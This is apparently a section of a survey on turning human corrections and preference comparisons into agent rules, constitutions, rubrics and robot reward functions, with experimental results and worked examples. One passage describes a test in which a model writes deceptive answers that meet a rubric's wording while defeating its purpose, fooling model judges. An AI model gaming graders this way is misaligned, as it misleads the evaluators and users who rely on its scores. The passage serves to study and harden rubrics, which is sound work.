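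In TellOnce, one model call writes each check along with three to nine example cases, including cases that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A second call sees the rule, the check and the cases, but not the expected answers, and must label every case itself. TellOnce sends the check back if any label differs from the expected answer. It then runs the check on the cases and activates it only if every result is right.

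In a test with 31 correctly written rules, 19 could not be judged reliably from what the system could observe, and TellOnce correctly wrote no checks for them. Of the other 12, 8 got a check that passed all its test cases. If a rule is clear but no check passes, the agent still receives the rule as guidance.

This procedure tests whether a check matches the rule, but not whether the rule matches what the user wanted. If TellOnce had inferred rule A from the refund log, the reviewing call would label a £450 refund to a customer of six years as needing referral, and would approve a check that correctly enforces the wrong rule. The two calls also use the same model in the experiments, so they may misread the rule in the same way.

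The first version's worked example shows that a check can enforce something the user didn't ask for. A user complained that the agent had left another log file behind and said it should clean these up before the project closes. TRACE turned this into a sensible rule to clean up log files when a sub-project ends. But the check it built from the rule runs before each command and blocks those that appear to write a file with a log-like name, so it restricts writing logs instead of ensuring that they are cleaned up at the end. As printed, the search patterns would also block a command that only displays a file called notes_2025.txt.

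TRACE replayed the original incident to test each new check, but that could not expose this error, because the incident involved a log file and the check does catch log files. The later version's example cases should help, since they must include at least one situation where the rule doesn't apply. The user would probably have spotted the problem if told "this will block any command that writes a numbered log file", but that requires showing them the check as well as the rule.

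### Remembering a rule and obeying it

TellOnce's designers added checks because agents often ignore rules that they have in front of them. They measured this with coding-agent transcripts from about two months of one AI researcher's work. The 32 transcripts contained 142 cases in which the agent had gone against a correction. From these, the team built 19 test tasks with the 29 checks mentioned earlier, each for a preference that had come up at least twice. They removed the preference from the task description and ran six models under five conditions:

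| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Up to five past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Scoped rules, with checks during the task | 70.1% |

Agents given past corrections through Mem0 still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences. Sometimes an agent repeated a rule in its plan and then failed to follow it while writing the code. Irrelevant rules do not seem to have been the problem, since removing them from the prompt made almost no difference (54.0% against 55.0%).

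With checks, compliance rose by about 15 points over the full list of rules. Part of this gain may come from extra attempts, because an agent that failed a check could try again up to three times. The experiment doesn't include agents given the same number of attempts with a general reminder to reread the rules. It also covers only one user's habits, which kept conflicting preferences out of the test but leaves open how the figures would differ for other users.

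Relevant rules also become harder to find as the library grows. TellOnce selected 93.3% of the rules relevant to a task when the library held 47 rules, but 80.0% when it held 497, and a larger share of its selections were irrelevant. The agent never receives the relevant rules that TellOnce misses, however well the checks work.

A wrong rule does more harm when an agent follows its rules more reliably. An agent that ignores its instructions nearly half the time will ignore a wrong one about as often. Under rule A, such an agent would let some large refunds to old customers through, as the manager wants, whereas a strict check would refer all of them. TellOnce lets the agent appeal a judgment by citing evidence, but a successful appeal clears only that output and leaves the rule unchanged.

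### Repeated mistakes on larger benchmarks

The first version of the system also went through two larger tests, in which simulated users supplied the corrections. ClawArena has multi-round coding tasks, and MemoryArena tests whether agents use information from earlier sessions. Zhou and colleagues added user preferences to both. After a training phase, they froze every system's memory, removed the relevant preference from the test prompts, and counted how often each system violated it.

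Agents with no memory violated the preference every time. With TRACE, the violation rate on ClawArena fell to 37.6% in new rounds of familiar scenarios and to 2.0% in new families of scenarios. The agents completed about as many coding tasks as before. On MemoryArena, the violation rate fell to 60.5% on familiar kinds of task, but only to 97.0% on unfamiliar ones.

Oddly, the rules worked better in new scenarios than in familiar ones on ClawArena, most likely because the preferences in the new scenarios were easier to satisfy. Mem0 also did better there, needing an average of 1.31 user messages per round compared with 1.51 in familiar scenarios, while TRACE needed 1.02 compared with 1.37. The 2.0% figure is therefore good evidence that checks beat memory alone, but weak evidence about how well the rules generalize. The 97.0% on MemoryArena shows a more basic limit, which Zhou and colleagues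 attribute to preferences that no existing rule covered. The system cannot learn a rule about a behaviour that nobody has ever corrected.

How well these results apply to real people depends on how closely the simulated users behave like them. Each simulated user worked from a written profile of preferences and decided at every turn whether to complain. To test the method, Zhou and colleagues built simulators for five AI researchers, using profiles drawn from their past corrections, and compared them with what the researchers had done at 790 points in their records. The simulators complained at 95.3% of the moments when a researcher had made a correction and stayed silent at 94.0% of the matched moments without one. They were much less accurate about the reason for a correction, and their complaints matched the preference behind the real one only 66.8% of the time.

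### Corrections that became programs

The trial-table system of Roy Choudhury and colleagues writes its rules as short programs. Because these run exactly as written, any error must come from the rule itself or from applying it in the wrong place.

In their October 2026 experiment, corrections on 299 questions raised the share of exactly correct answer tables on the 1,201 held-out questions from 52.6% to 68.5%. Of the 31 families of questions, 10 improved by more than one point and 20 barely changed. The largest improvement was on dosing schedules, where F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1%. Trial records describe these schedules in free text, and a few corrections were enough to show the system which answer format to use.

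Before accepting a program, the system checks it against the corrected values. If a family has at least six distinct values, the system withholds 30% of them while writing the program, then requires at least 90% agreement on both the withheld values and the rest. Some families are essentially look-up tables, such as a list of drugs with their targets, where the withheld entries cannot be worked out from the others. For these, the system fits the program to all the values and requires 95% agreement, which leaves no values for an independent test.

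Each of these tests covers only one family. The program that ruined the answers on anti-VEGF drugs had passed its test on the neighbouring family it came from. An expert reading its validation record would therefore have seen a good score, and would still have had to ask whether the program's scope was too wide.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues call expert approval a required step, but in their experiment the software marked every program that passed validation as "approved", and no clinician used the system. The team plans a study in which reviewers will approve or reject the rules, and will measure how long they take and how much they agree. A clinic that adopts such a system should make sure that a person has read each rule marked "approved".

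### Rules from comments and from failures

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) turns free-form comments into metrics for judging agents. Someone watches an agent and writes, for example, that it should not click a disabled button again. A language model splits the comment into separate points and links each to something the agent did. Another model groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A third model call rates new work as good, bad or not applicable on each metric.

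Zhu and colleagues use two scores to choose between sets of metrics. Coverage is the share of points in people's comments that match one of the model's ratings, with the same verdict. Redundancy is the share of ratings that match nothing in the comments. They choose the least redundant of the sets with nearly the highest coverage. The best sets covered 88% of the points in comments on two web-browsing benchmarks, but only 60% on a benchmark of social conversations. Both scores depend on people mentioning what they care about, so a metric for something important that commenters forgot to mention would count as redundant.

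When Zhu and colleagues removed the examples and kept only the definitions, coverage fell by as much as 30%. A reviewer who reads a one-line rule without its examples may therefore understand it differently from the model that applies it.

Human annotators checked most of the process and fully agreed with between 90% and 95% of the model's outputs at each step they checked. They did not check the grouping of points into metrics, because sorting more than 400 points would have taken too long. Grouping is the step most like writing a rule, since it turns particular comments into general standards, but it was checked only indirectly, through coverage and redundancy. A manager asked to approve rules drawn from hundreds of corrections would face the same problem, because judging each rule properly means going back to the cases behind it.

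The metrics helped improve agents. Two of the researchers used them as targets while rewriting the prompt for an agent that plays a puzzle game, and its success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% over three rounds. On a web-browsing benchmark, where the metrics were used to select examples for further training, the success rate rose from 34.8% to 39.7%.

RIMRULE learns rules from failures, without human comments or approval. Gao and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed CIPHER, gave a language model both the failed attempt and the correct sequence of steps for each task. In one task, an agent searched for a medieval prince's maternal grandfather in a single query and found nothing. The model proposed a rule to look up such relationships one at a time, starting with the mother. RIMRULE keeps a proposed rule only if it improves the result on the task that prompted it, then uses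 the minimum description length principle to shorten the whole collection.

With these rules, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.1% on one benchmark and from 50.1% to 56.6% on another. The method of shortening the collection affected accuracy. On the second benchmark, the unshortened rules gave 54.8%, but rules that a language model had merged simply by following a prompt gave 52.1%.

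Gao and colleagues also warn that the rules could be applied outside their intended scope. They suggest that people can audit or remove the rules because they are readable, but did not test whether people would find the bad ones.

### Why the scores don't measure approval

These benchmarks give good evidence that written rules can reduce repeated mistakes, especially when something checks that the agent obeys them. Researchers can measure this because they already know the right answer, whether it is a hidden preference, a labelled check, a reference table or a correct sequence of steps. A reviewer usually has no known answer to compare a rule with. For example, the manager with the refund log has only four plausible sentences and a memory of some worries about new accounts.

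None of the experiments described so far in this section had a person accept or reject a rule, so none measured how often reviewers accept right rules or wrong ones. Those two rates determine how useful approval is. Simulated users could not have supplied them, because a simulator is given written preferences and could reject a wrong rule by comparing the two texts, while real people often have to work out what they want as they read the rule.

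Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, gave real users control over such rules. Their system helps people organize seminars and turns their edits and decisions into readable policies. In the paper's example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom, and the organizer replies that Zoom is allowed. The system adds a general policy allowing Zoom talks, and would later grant a student speaker the same request without asking the organizer. The organizer may well want that policy, or may have made an exception for a professor who was hard to book.

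Ten people used the system in a laboratory over two days, and it also had three real deployments. The laboratory participants grew more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the system more over time, though they still wanted control over unusual cases. Their growing comfort doesn't show that they were catching bad policies, because people who had stopped reading the policies could feel just as comfortable.

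A direct test would show people a mix of right and wrong rules learned from their own corrections and record which ones they approve. The benchmarks have already produced wrong rules that could be used, including the anti-VEGF program, the check that blocks log files, and the movie-review preference for whimsy.

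## Reconstruction tests of constitutions drawn from preference data

Preference comparisons contain less information than edits, but developers collect thousands of them to train and rank language models. Several research teams have tried to condense these comparisons into short lists of principles. They usually judge a list by reconstruction. A model reads the principles and chooses between the same pairs of answers, and the researchers count how often it picks the answer the person picked.

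### Inverse constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues define the inverse constitutional AI problem as finding the constitution c that maximizes

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the recorded choices, and p_M(c) for the choices a model M makes with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and n is the largest number of principles allowed, which was five in most of the experiments. Since agreement is measured with a particular model, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

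Their 2024 algorithm, known as ICAI, looks for a good list in five steps:

1. Generate: a language model sees one pair of answers and the person's choice, and suggests rules that might explain it. One of its two prompts asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt gave too little variety.
2. Cluster: the algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. Subsample: it keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
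4. Test: the model applies each principle to every pair, and records which answer the principle favours or that it doesn't apply.
5. Filter: the algorithm drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues first ran the reconstruction test on synthetic data, using 30 pairs of answers written to follow three known rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between answers to instructions. They drew up lists of rules from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. In both cases they also reversed every choice to see whether a list could make a model choose against its default preferences.

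| Recorded choices | Reproduced without a list | Reproduced with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic: truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic: the same, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The reversed rows are the best evidence that the lists contain real information, since the models would rarely have made those choices without them. On the ordinary AlpacaEval data, GPT-4o reproduced more choices without a list than with one. Its score of 68.5% with the list doesn't show that the list explains anything, because its default choices already mostly matched the annotators'. Results also depended on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced only 39.5% of the choices in the reversed data when given the lists that GPT-4o had written for it.

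Reading the lists can reveal errors that don't show in the scores. The paper says one of the synthetic rules was to prefer green T-shirts to blue ones, but the best list has two principles favouring blue and reproduced 29 of the 30 choices. A third of the pairs were about T-shirts, so a list with the colours reversed could not have scored so well. The data probably favoured blue, contrary to the paper's description.

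The best-scoring list for the ordinary AlpacaEval data begins with "Select the response that includes redundant information." Three of the six runs produced a principle favouring wordy or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues later used a smaller model to test a nearly identical principle on larger datasets. Where it applied, it matched only 40% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and 35% on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics. Yet overly long answers won slightly more than half the time on both. People may have liked the extra detail in long answers and put up with the repetition, in which case the link between redundancy and preference was spurious.

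A reviewer would probably remove that principle. Findeis and colleagues advise users to inspect every list before using it. Their software also displays a warning that a principle may match the choices without being the reason for them.

### From a list to a decision

*Inverse Constitutional AI* left the model to work out how to apply the list of principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examines that step using the three roles described earlier. The discoverer proposes principles. For each pair of answers, the annotator goes through the principles and votes under each one for either answer or "not applicable". The executor then makes the final choice. The same language model can play all three roles.

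Two measures describe a single principle. Coverage is the share of comparisons where the annotator judges that the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those where it favours the person's choice. For example, if a principle about bullet points applies to 80 of 400 comparisons and favours the person's choice in 56 of them, its coverage is 20% and its accuracy is 70%.

Clifford and colleagues used six models to draw lists of 30 principles from each of three datasets, AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They then kept each list fixed and changed the executor, the method that applies the principles to choose between answers. A model judge reads the principles and picks the better answer. A majority vote counts the annotator's votes on the principles, while a priority vote uses only the vote of the most accurate principle that applies. A trained decision tree checks one principle's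 vote at a time. The table gives the share of unseen choices that each executor reproduced, with the original principles and with principles from a refined method called ICAI+.

| Executor | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote picked the same answer in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% if both had chosen at random. The averages imply that when they disagreed, the judge matched the person's choice in 57% of cases and the majority vote matched it in the rest, so the judge was only slightly more reliable in those cases.

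Some of the judge's advantage probably comes from something other than the listed principles. In one run on AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the 128 test comparisons, yet the judge reproduced 68.0% of the choices, compared with 61.7% for the majority vote. The judge is prompted to choose the better answer overall based on the principles, and it can fall back on the model's own preferences when the principles don't help.

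The votes also depend on which model annotates the comparisons. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% with ICAI+ principles. A single model that annotated the same comparisons twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, even at the least random setting. About 8 points of the disagreement come from differences between models, and the rest comes from models' inconsistency with themselves. If a business approves a list of principles and then switches to another model, some decisions will change even though the wording hasn't, so the reviewer should check test cases again before the switch.

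### Three principles, opposite decisions

Suppose the manager of the shop also compares draft replies to customers, and the system infers three principles from the choices:

- Prefer the reply that states the refund policy correctly (accuracy 80%).
- Prefer the shorter reply (accuracy 65%).
- Prefer the friendlier reply (accuracy 60%).

A customer asks when a refund will arrive. Reply A correctly explains, in four stiff paragraphs, that it takes up to ten working days. Reply B cheerfully but falsely promises the money tomorrow. The first principle favors A and the other two favor B, so a majority vote selects B. A priority vote selects A because the first principle, which is about policy, is the most accurate.

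Weighting the votes doesn't remove the ambiguity. One standard method gives each principle a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy, which is the right weight if the principles err independently. With these weights, A gets 1.39 and B gets 0.62 + 0.41 = 1.02, so the shop sends A. If the accuracies of the second and third principles were 70% and 65%, B would get 1.47 and win. A model judge would probably reject B for its false promise, but the list has no rule that honesty outweighs charm.

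A manager who approves these three principles has therefore not approved either reply. A majority vote ignores the order of the principles, though many people would assume that correctness comes first because it is at the top of the list.

Reviewers have to approve a general procedure for settling conflicts along with the list of principles, because there are too many possible conflicts to settle individually. If three principles apply, there are three possible conflicts, since any one can disagree with the other two. If 30 apply, there are 2²⁹ − 1, or about 537 million. "Count the votes" and "follow the most accurate principle that applies" are both short enough for reviewers to approve, but they can't read the procedure inside a model judge. The ICAI+ results suggest that a readable procedure can perform nearly as well, because a majority vote scored within a point of the judge.

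Decision trees suit some such procedures much better than others. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree that reproduces a majority vote among d principles, for odd d, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 end points, whereas a priority vote needs only 59. A tree small enough for a person to check will therefore tend to follow a few principles in order, even if the people who made the choices were weighing many considerations at once.

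### What ICAI+ changes

ICAI+ changes only how the system discovers principles. It tests each candidate principle on a sample of up to 100 comparisons and discards it early if it hardly ever applies or, in most runs, if its accuracy is below 55%. If accuracy is between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ gives the discoverer examples that the principle got right and wrong, and the discoverer rewrites the principle to fix the errors. The new version goes through the same test.

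The original method often produced principles such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags", which applies to very few requests. A typical ICAI+ principle is to prefer concrete details about features unless the user asks for brevity. Such exceptions show when the principle applies, which a reviewer needs to know to judge it. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, so the executor had less to decide on its own.

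The judge's accuracy rose by only a point, and different models agreed about as little as before on which answer a principle favoured. Improving the coverage and accuracy of individual principles evidently doesn't guarantee a better list, partly because several good principles may cover the same cases. Some of the rewritten principles are also hard to understand. One is to prefer accurate, actionable instructions unless their correctness is the main focus, and in that case to prioritize accuracy. That exception may have fixed a few errors in the sample, but a reviewer would struggle to name a case in which it changes the decision.

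### Why different lists fit equally well

Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with two models. DeepSeek's list of principles reproduced 65.7% of the test choices and GPT-4o-mini's reproduced 66.0%, a difference of about one comparison in 400. DeepSeek's principles favour answers that show understanding of the user's concern or stay in character. GPT-4o-mini's favour answers that invite the user to elaborate, give practical advice on cash flow or avoid mentioning earlier recipe failures. The researchers picked these two runs for their close scores, so the comparison shows that different lists can score almost equally, but not how often they do.

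This happens for several reasons. Features of good answers tend to occur together, so a principle about empathy and one about inviting questions may favour the same answer, much as rules A and B both match the refund log. Principles that rarely apply can change without much effect on the score. A model judge also fills gaps in either list with the same background preferences.

Two lists can have the same score and still differ widely. If each reproduces 66% of choices, both must be right on at least 32% of them, but they could disagree on all the rest. To choose between them, a reviewer needs to see comparisons on which they disagree.

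Findeis and colleagues also warn that preference data may reward a harmful principle even when the list of principles drawn from it contains none, since another list that fits the data equally well might include one.

### Finding what the data reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for such hidden patterns without asking a model to guess the reason for each choice. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits its input into a few nameable features, then learns 32 ways the answers in a dataset differ, about four of which are active in any one pair.

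A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature. To check the name, another model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the labels don't track its strength. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for the difference in length between the two answers.

The method found several preferences that a developer would not want a model to learn. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and in the examples, users chose toxic answers over appropriate refusals. In HH-RLHF, a dataset collected to train assistants, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A model trained on those choices might learn to sound more certain than is justified.

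In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions. A principle against mentioning it would fit the recorded choices but would lead to bad answers when somebody asks how to cut their home's energy use. A reviewer couldn't spot this mistake from the principle's wording alone and would need to see what the users had asked.

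Movva and colleagues then tested what happens when people reject a pattern. They took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons with the strongest preference against refusals, reversed the recorded choices, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other tests, such as mathematics and following instructions, hardly changed. This is good evidence that a human veto can improve a model once someone has found the right pattern to veto. Most developers would recognize a preference for toxic answers as unwanted, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about less obvious mistakes.

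The team also compared their features with principles from the original ICAI method on five datasets, taking the top ten from each method on each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 predicted people's choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. ICAI did not find the preference against refusals, so reviewers using it would have had no chance to reject that rule. Each method found some preferences that the other missed, so a cautious team could use both.

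Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 would help someone understand the data. The ratings did not measure whether a model should follow the feature descriptions as rules.

### How much a list can capture

Even a perfect list of principles would leave out some of what people respond to. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much by comparing models that saw only scores on written criteria with models that could also learn directly from the texts. They used 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, including prizes, readers' votes, a conference's decisions on papers, and developers' decisions to accept a code change.

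Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They tended to miss more of it when more people took part in the judgment. A reviewer can therefore expect a list of principles for refund decisions to be more complete than one for short stories.

A gap could also arise because the search had missed some useful criteria. To allow for this, Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of the missing ones with a method that biologists use to count unseen animals:

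missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ) + an allowance for rare, valuable criteria

G is the improvement from the last round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.4 points and 20% of its proposals were new, the first term is 0.1 points, so more searching would probably add little.

They also screened the criteria for spurious patterns. One test checks for signals from outside the text, such as the time of day it was posted. Another checks for criteria that merely accompany something else, as first-person writing might accompany a popular genre. In a third, a language model judges whether the criterion describes a quality worth valuing. A human reviewer would answer a similar question during ratification.

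### Grading rubrics and who checks them

Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer, to train models as well as to test them. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that derives 20 reusable criteria from preference comparisons. On one dataset, a model proposed criteria that might separate the preferred answer from the other, and the system merged 3,151 of these into 711 before selecting the final set.

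An additional step drops criteria that distinguish the two answers but don't predict which one people prefer. For example, the answers in many pairs may differ in length, but the longer one wins only about half the time. With this step, judges picked the preferred answer 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%.

Roy and colleagues also tested whether an answer could satisfy a criterion's wording while defeating its purpose. They give the example of a shop that accepts returned electronics for 30 days. A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" replies may give a high score to a fluent one that wrongly says 60 days. In the test, one model writes a deceptive answer, another scores it, and a third, which isn't shown the score, decides whether the answer defeats the criterion's purpose. The deceptive answers succeeded 46.4% of the time before they revised the criteria and 36.0% afterwards.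 Agreement between judges hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

Six methods of writing rubrics, including ICAI, went through the same audit, and none did best on every measure. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which derives criteria from individual comparisons and compresses them into a core set, had the best accuracy and was the hardest to fool. All the judges were models, so the results don't show which rubrics people would approve or whether their approval would be justified.

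Other recent methods also rely on automatic checks. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that tests each criterion against the user's history and removes those that don't hold across it. This should catch a preference that appeared only once, but it would not catch rule A, which holds across the manager's entire refund log. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' comments and uses a language model to compare those criteria with reference rubrics. Further refinement covered more of the reference criteria, but in some fields it also added more unsuitable ones.

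The number of criteria makes human checking difficult. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 75,251 criteria for 5,651 research questions, about 13 for each. The paper suggests combining human and model checks in future work. On one benchmark of professional questions, *Rubricon* (2026) reports that automatic rubrics averaged 38.8 criteria, compared with 16.6 for rubrics written by experts.

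*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a system by Shi and colleagues in which a model drafts a rubric and experts revise it once. People who graded with the shared rubric agreed with one another more. Greater agreement is useful, but people can also agree because they all apply the same mistaken criterion.

*APTER* (2026) describes a more thorough check, although its criteria come from experts instead of preference data. When an expert disagrees with the model judge, the expert decides whether the fault lies in the answer, the judge's use of the rubric, the rubric itself, or the criteria behind it. Each diagnosis leads to a different repair. The manager whose assistant promised a refund tomorrow could use a similar procedure. If the annotator had wrongly voted that the promise matched the policy, rewriting the principles might not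 help. If all three votes were right, the manager would need to change how the executor combines them.

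## Simulations and robot studies of rewards inferred from corrections

People also correct machines by hand, for example by pushing a robot arm away from a laptop without giving a reason. The robot can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the push. The result is usually a set of numerical weights, which the robot can plan with directly but a person may find hard to judge.

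### How a robot interprets a push

Most of these methods assume that a person is more likely to choose a correction c the higher its reward R(c):

P(c | R) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

The sum covers every correction the person could have made, including no correction at all. β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Suppose the person can only push the arm or leave it alone, and pushing is worth 1 more to them. They push half the time if β is 0, 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3.

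Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee. Its reward is a weighted sum of two features, the cup's height above the table and its distance from the person, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot starts with no weight on height and a weight of 0.1 on distance, so it slightly prefers to keep the cup away from the person. The person wants the cup carried lower and presses the robot's arm down, but in doing so also pulls the arm towards their own body.

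The robot works out a corrected path by spreading the force of the push along its planned one. It then looks for weights w that make the corrected path score better than the planned one, without moving too far from the old weights:

maximize β × (w · ΔΦ) − |w − w_old|² / 2α

Here ΔΦ is the change in the features and α sets how fast the robot learns. The solution is simple:

w_new = w_old + αβ × ΔΦ

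If αβ is 1, each weight changes by exactly as much as its feature did:

| | Height above table | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Corrected path | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Old weight | 0 | 0.1 |
| New weight, updating both | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| New weight, updating only the larger change | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The robot has correctly learned to carry the cup lower. But if it updates both weights, it now also prefers to carry hot coffee close to the person, who never asked for that.

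Updating only the feature that changed most avoids the error in this example. If the push had lowered the cup by 0.2 and brought it 0.3 closer to the person, the same rule would have made the error worse, because the robot would have changed only the weight that the person meant to leave alone.

### Experiments with robot arms

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested both versions of the update in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, parts of which they had published in 2017 and 2018. They first simulated a person who wanted a cup carried lower but tended to pull it towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 points along the path when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two versions behaved identically when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

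Ten people then worked with a real robot arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. In one condition the arm learned from pushes, and in the other it gave way to a push and then returned to its original plan, as most such robots did at the time. The learning arm required less force and time from people, and they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 1.70 for the other. They did not find it any more predictable (4.70 against 4.90), which suggests that people could teach the robot without knowing what it had learned. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

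In a second study, 12 people corrected either one wrong weight or two. When both were wrong, the robot that updated one weight at a time ended up closer to the right reward. When only the weight on height was wrong, this robot protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what they had taught it.

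In both studies, the researchers decided what the robot should do and showed participants the desired path. The results are therefore good evidence about how well people can convey a preference they already know, but not about preferences they are still working out. The new weights also took effect immediately, without anyone approving them, so a participant who noticed a mistake could only push the robot again.

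Losey and colleagues treated each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that interprets connected pushes together, which makes sense if someone needs several pushes to convey one wish.

### When no available reward explains the push

These updates assume that the robot's model already includes the feature the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when it doesn't. In one example, a person turned a cup upright, but the robot's model included only height. The robot treated the accidental changes in height as deliberate, and its path began to wobble up and down.

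Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to estimate β afresh from each push:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the force the person applied, u* is the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and height is the only known feature. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways gives a β of 1, because nearly all of the effort went into changing the height. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways gives a β of 0.06. The sideways effort probably served some purpose that the known features don't cover, so the robot barely changes its weights.

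In a study with 12 people, this method brought the robot's path closer to the intended one on tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference where the robot had it. Participants also reported less unwanted learning. The robot still didn't discover what people wanted, but a reviewer could at least use a low β to recognize that none of the available rules explains a correction.

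A coincidence can make this check fail. In another test, 12 people guided the arm by hand while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot also lacked. From one starting position, the robot rightly had little confidence in any explanation. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot knew about. For one of these paths, it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The refund log would produce the same false confidence if it recorded the size of each refund but not the age of the account. Rule A would explain all eight overrides, so the system couldn't tell that anything was missing.

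Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use information about when a person steps in, drawing on 876 corrections by 120 people. Their method assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the correction, either steadily or after a peak. Comparing the corrected path with the planned one worked well for inferring the person's goal, while using the behaviour before the correction worked well for predicting when people would intervene. Combining the two did well on both tasks, even for people whose corrections the system had not seen. However, a spurious pattern could also predict interventions, so accurate prediction does not show that the method has identified why people intervene.

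In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a person correct a robot arm by moving the objects around it instead of moving the arm. They placed a cup next to a laptop and gave corrections that steered the arm away from both, although only the laptop mattered. None of the models they tried could learn from the arm's movements that the cup was irrelevant, and all of them treated the whole area as dangerous. With an environment edit, the arm repeats the same movement while the person moves the laptop out of its way. Only the laptop's position changes, so it is the only available explanation for the correction. One model learned a reward close to the right one from these edits.

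Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method failed. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop. Still, the edit separates two features that had always appeared together, as a £60 refund to a week-old account does.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Approval of a reward is also evidence of what people want, and a system can take it more or less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat even an explicitly stated reward as a clue to the intended one, because designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and may not have considered others.

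*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) summarizes the central assumption: designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. With the same choice model as before, this becomes

P(stated | intended) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well the behaviour produced by the stated reward scores, in training, under the intended one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. In a new situation where the likely rewards disagree, the robot avoids the options whose value is most uncertain.

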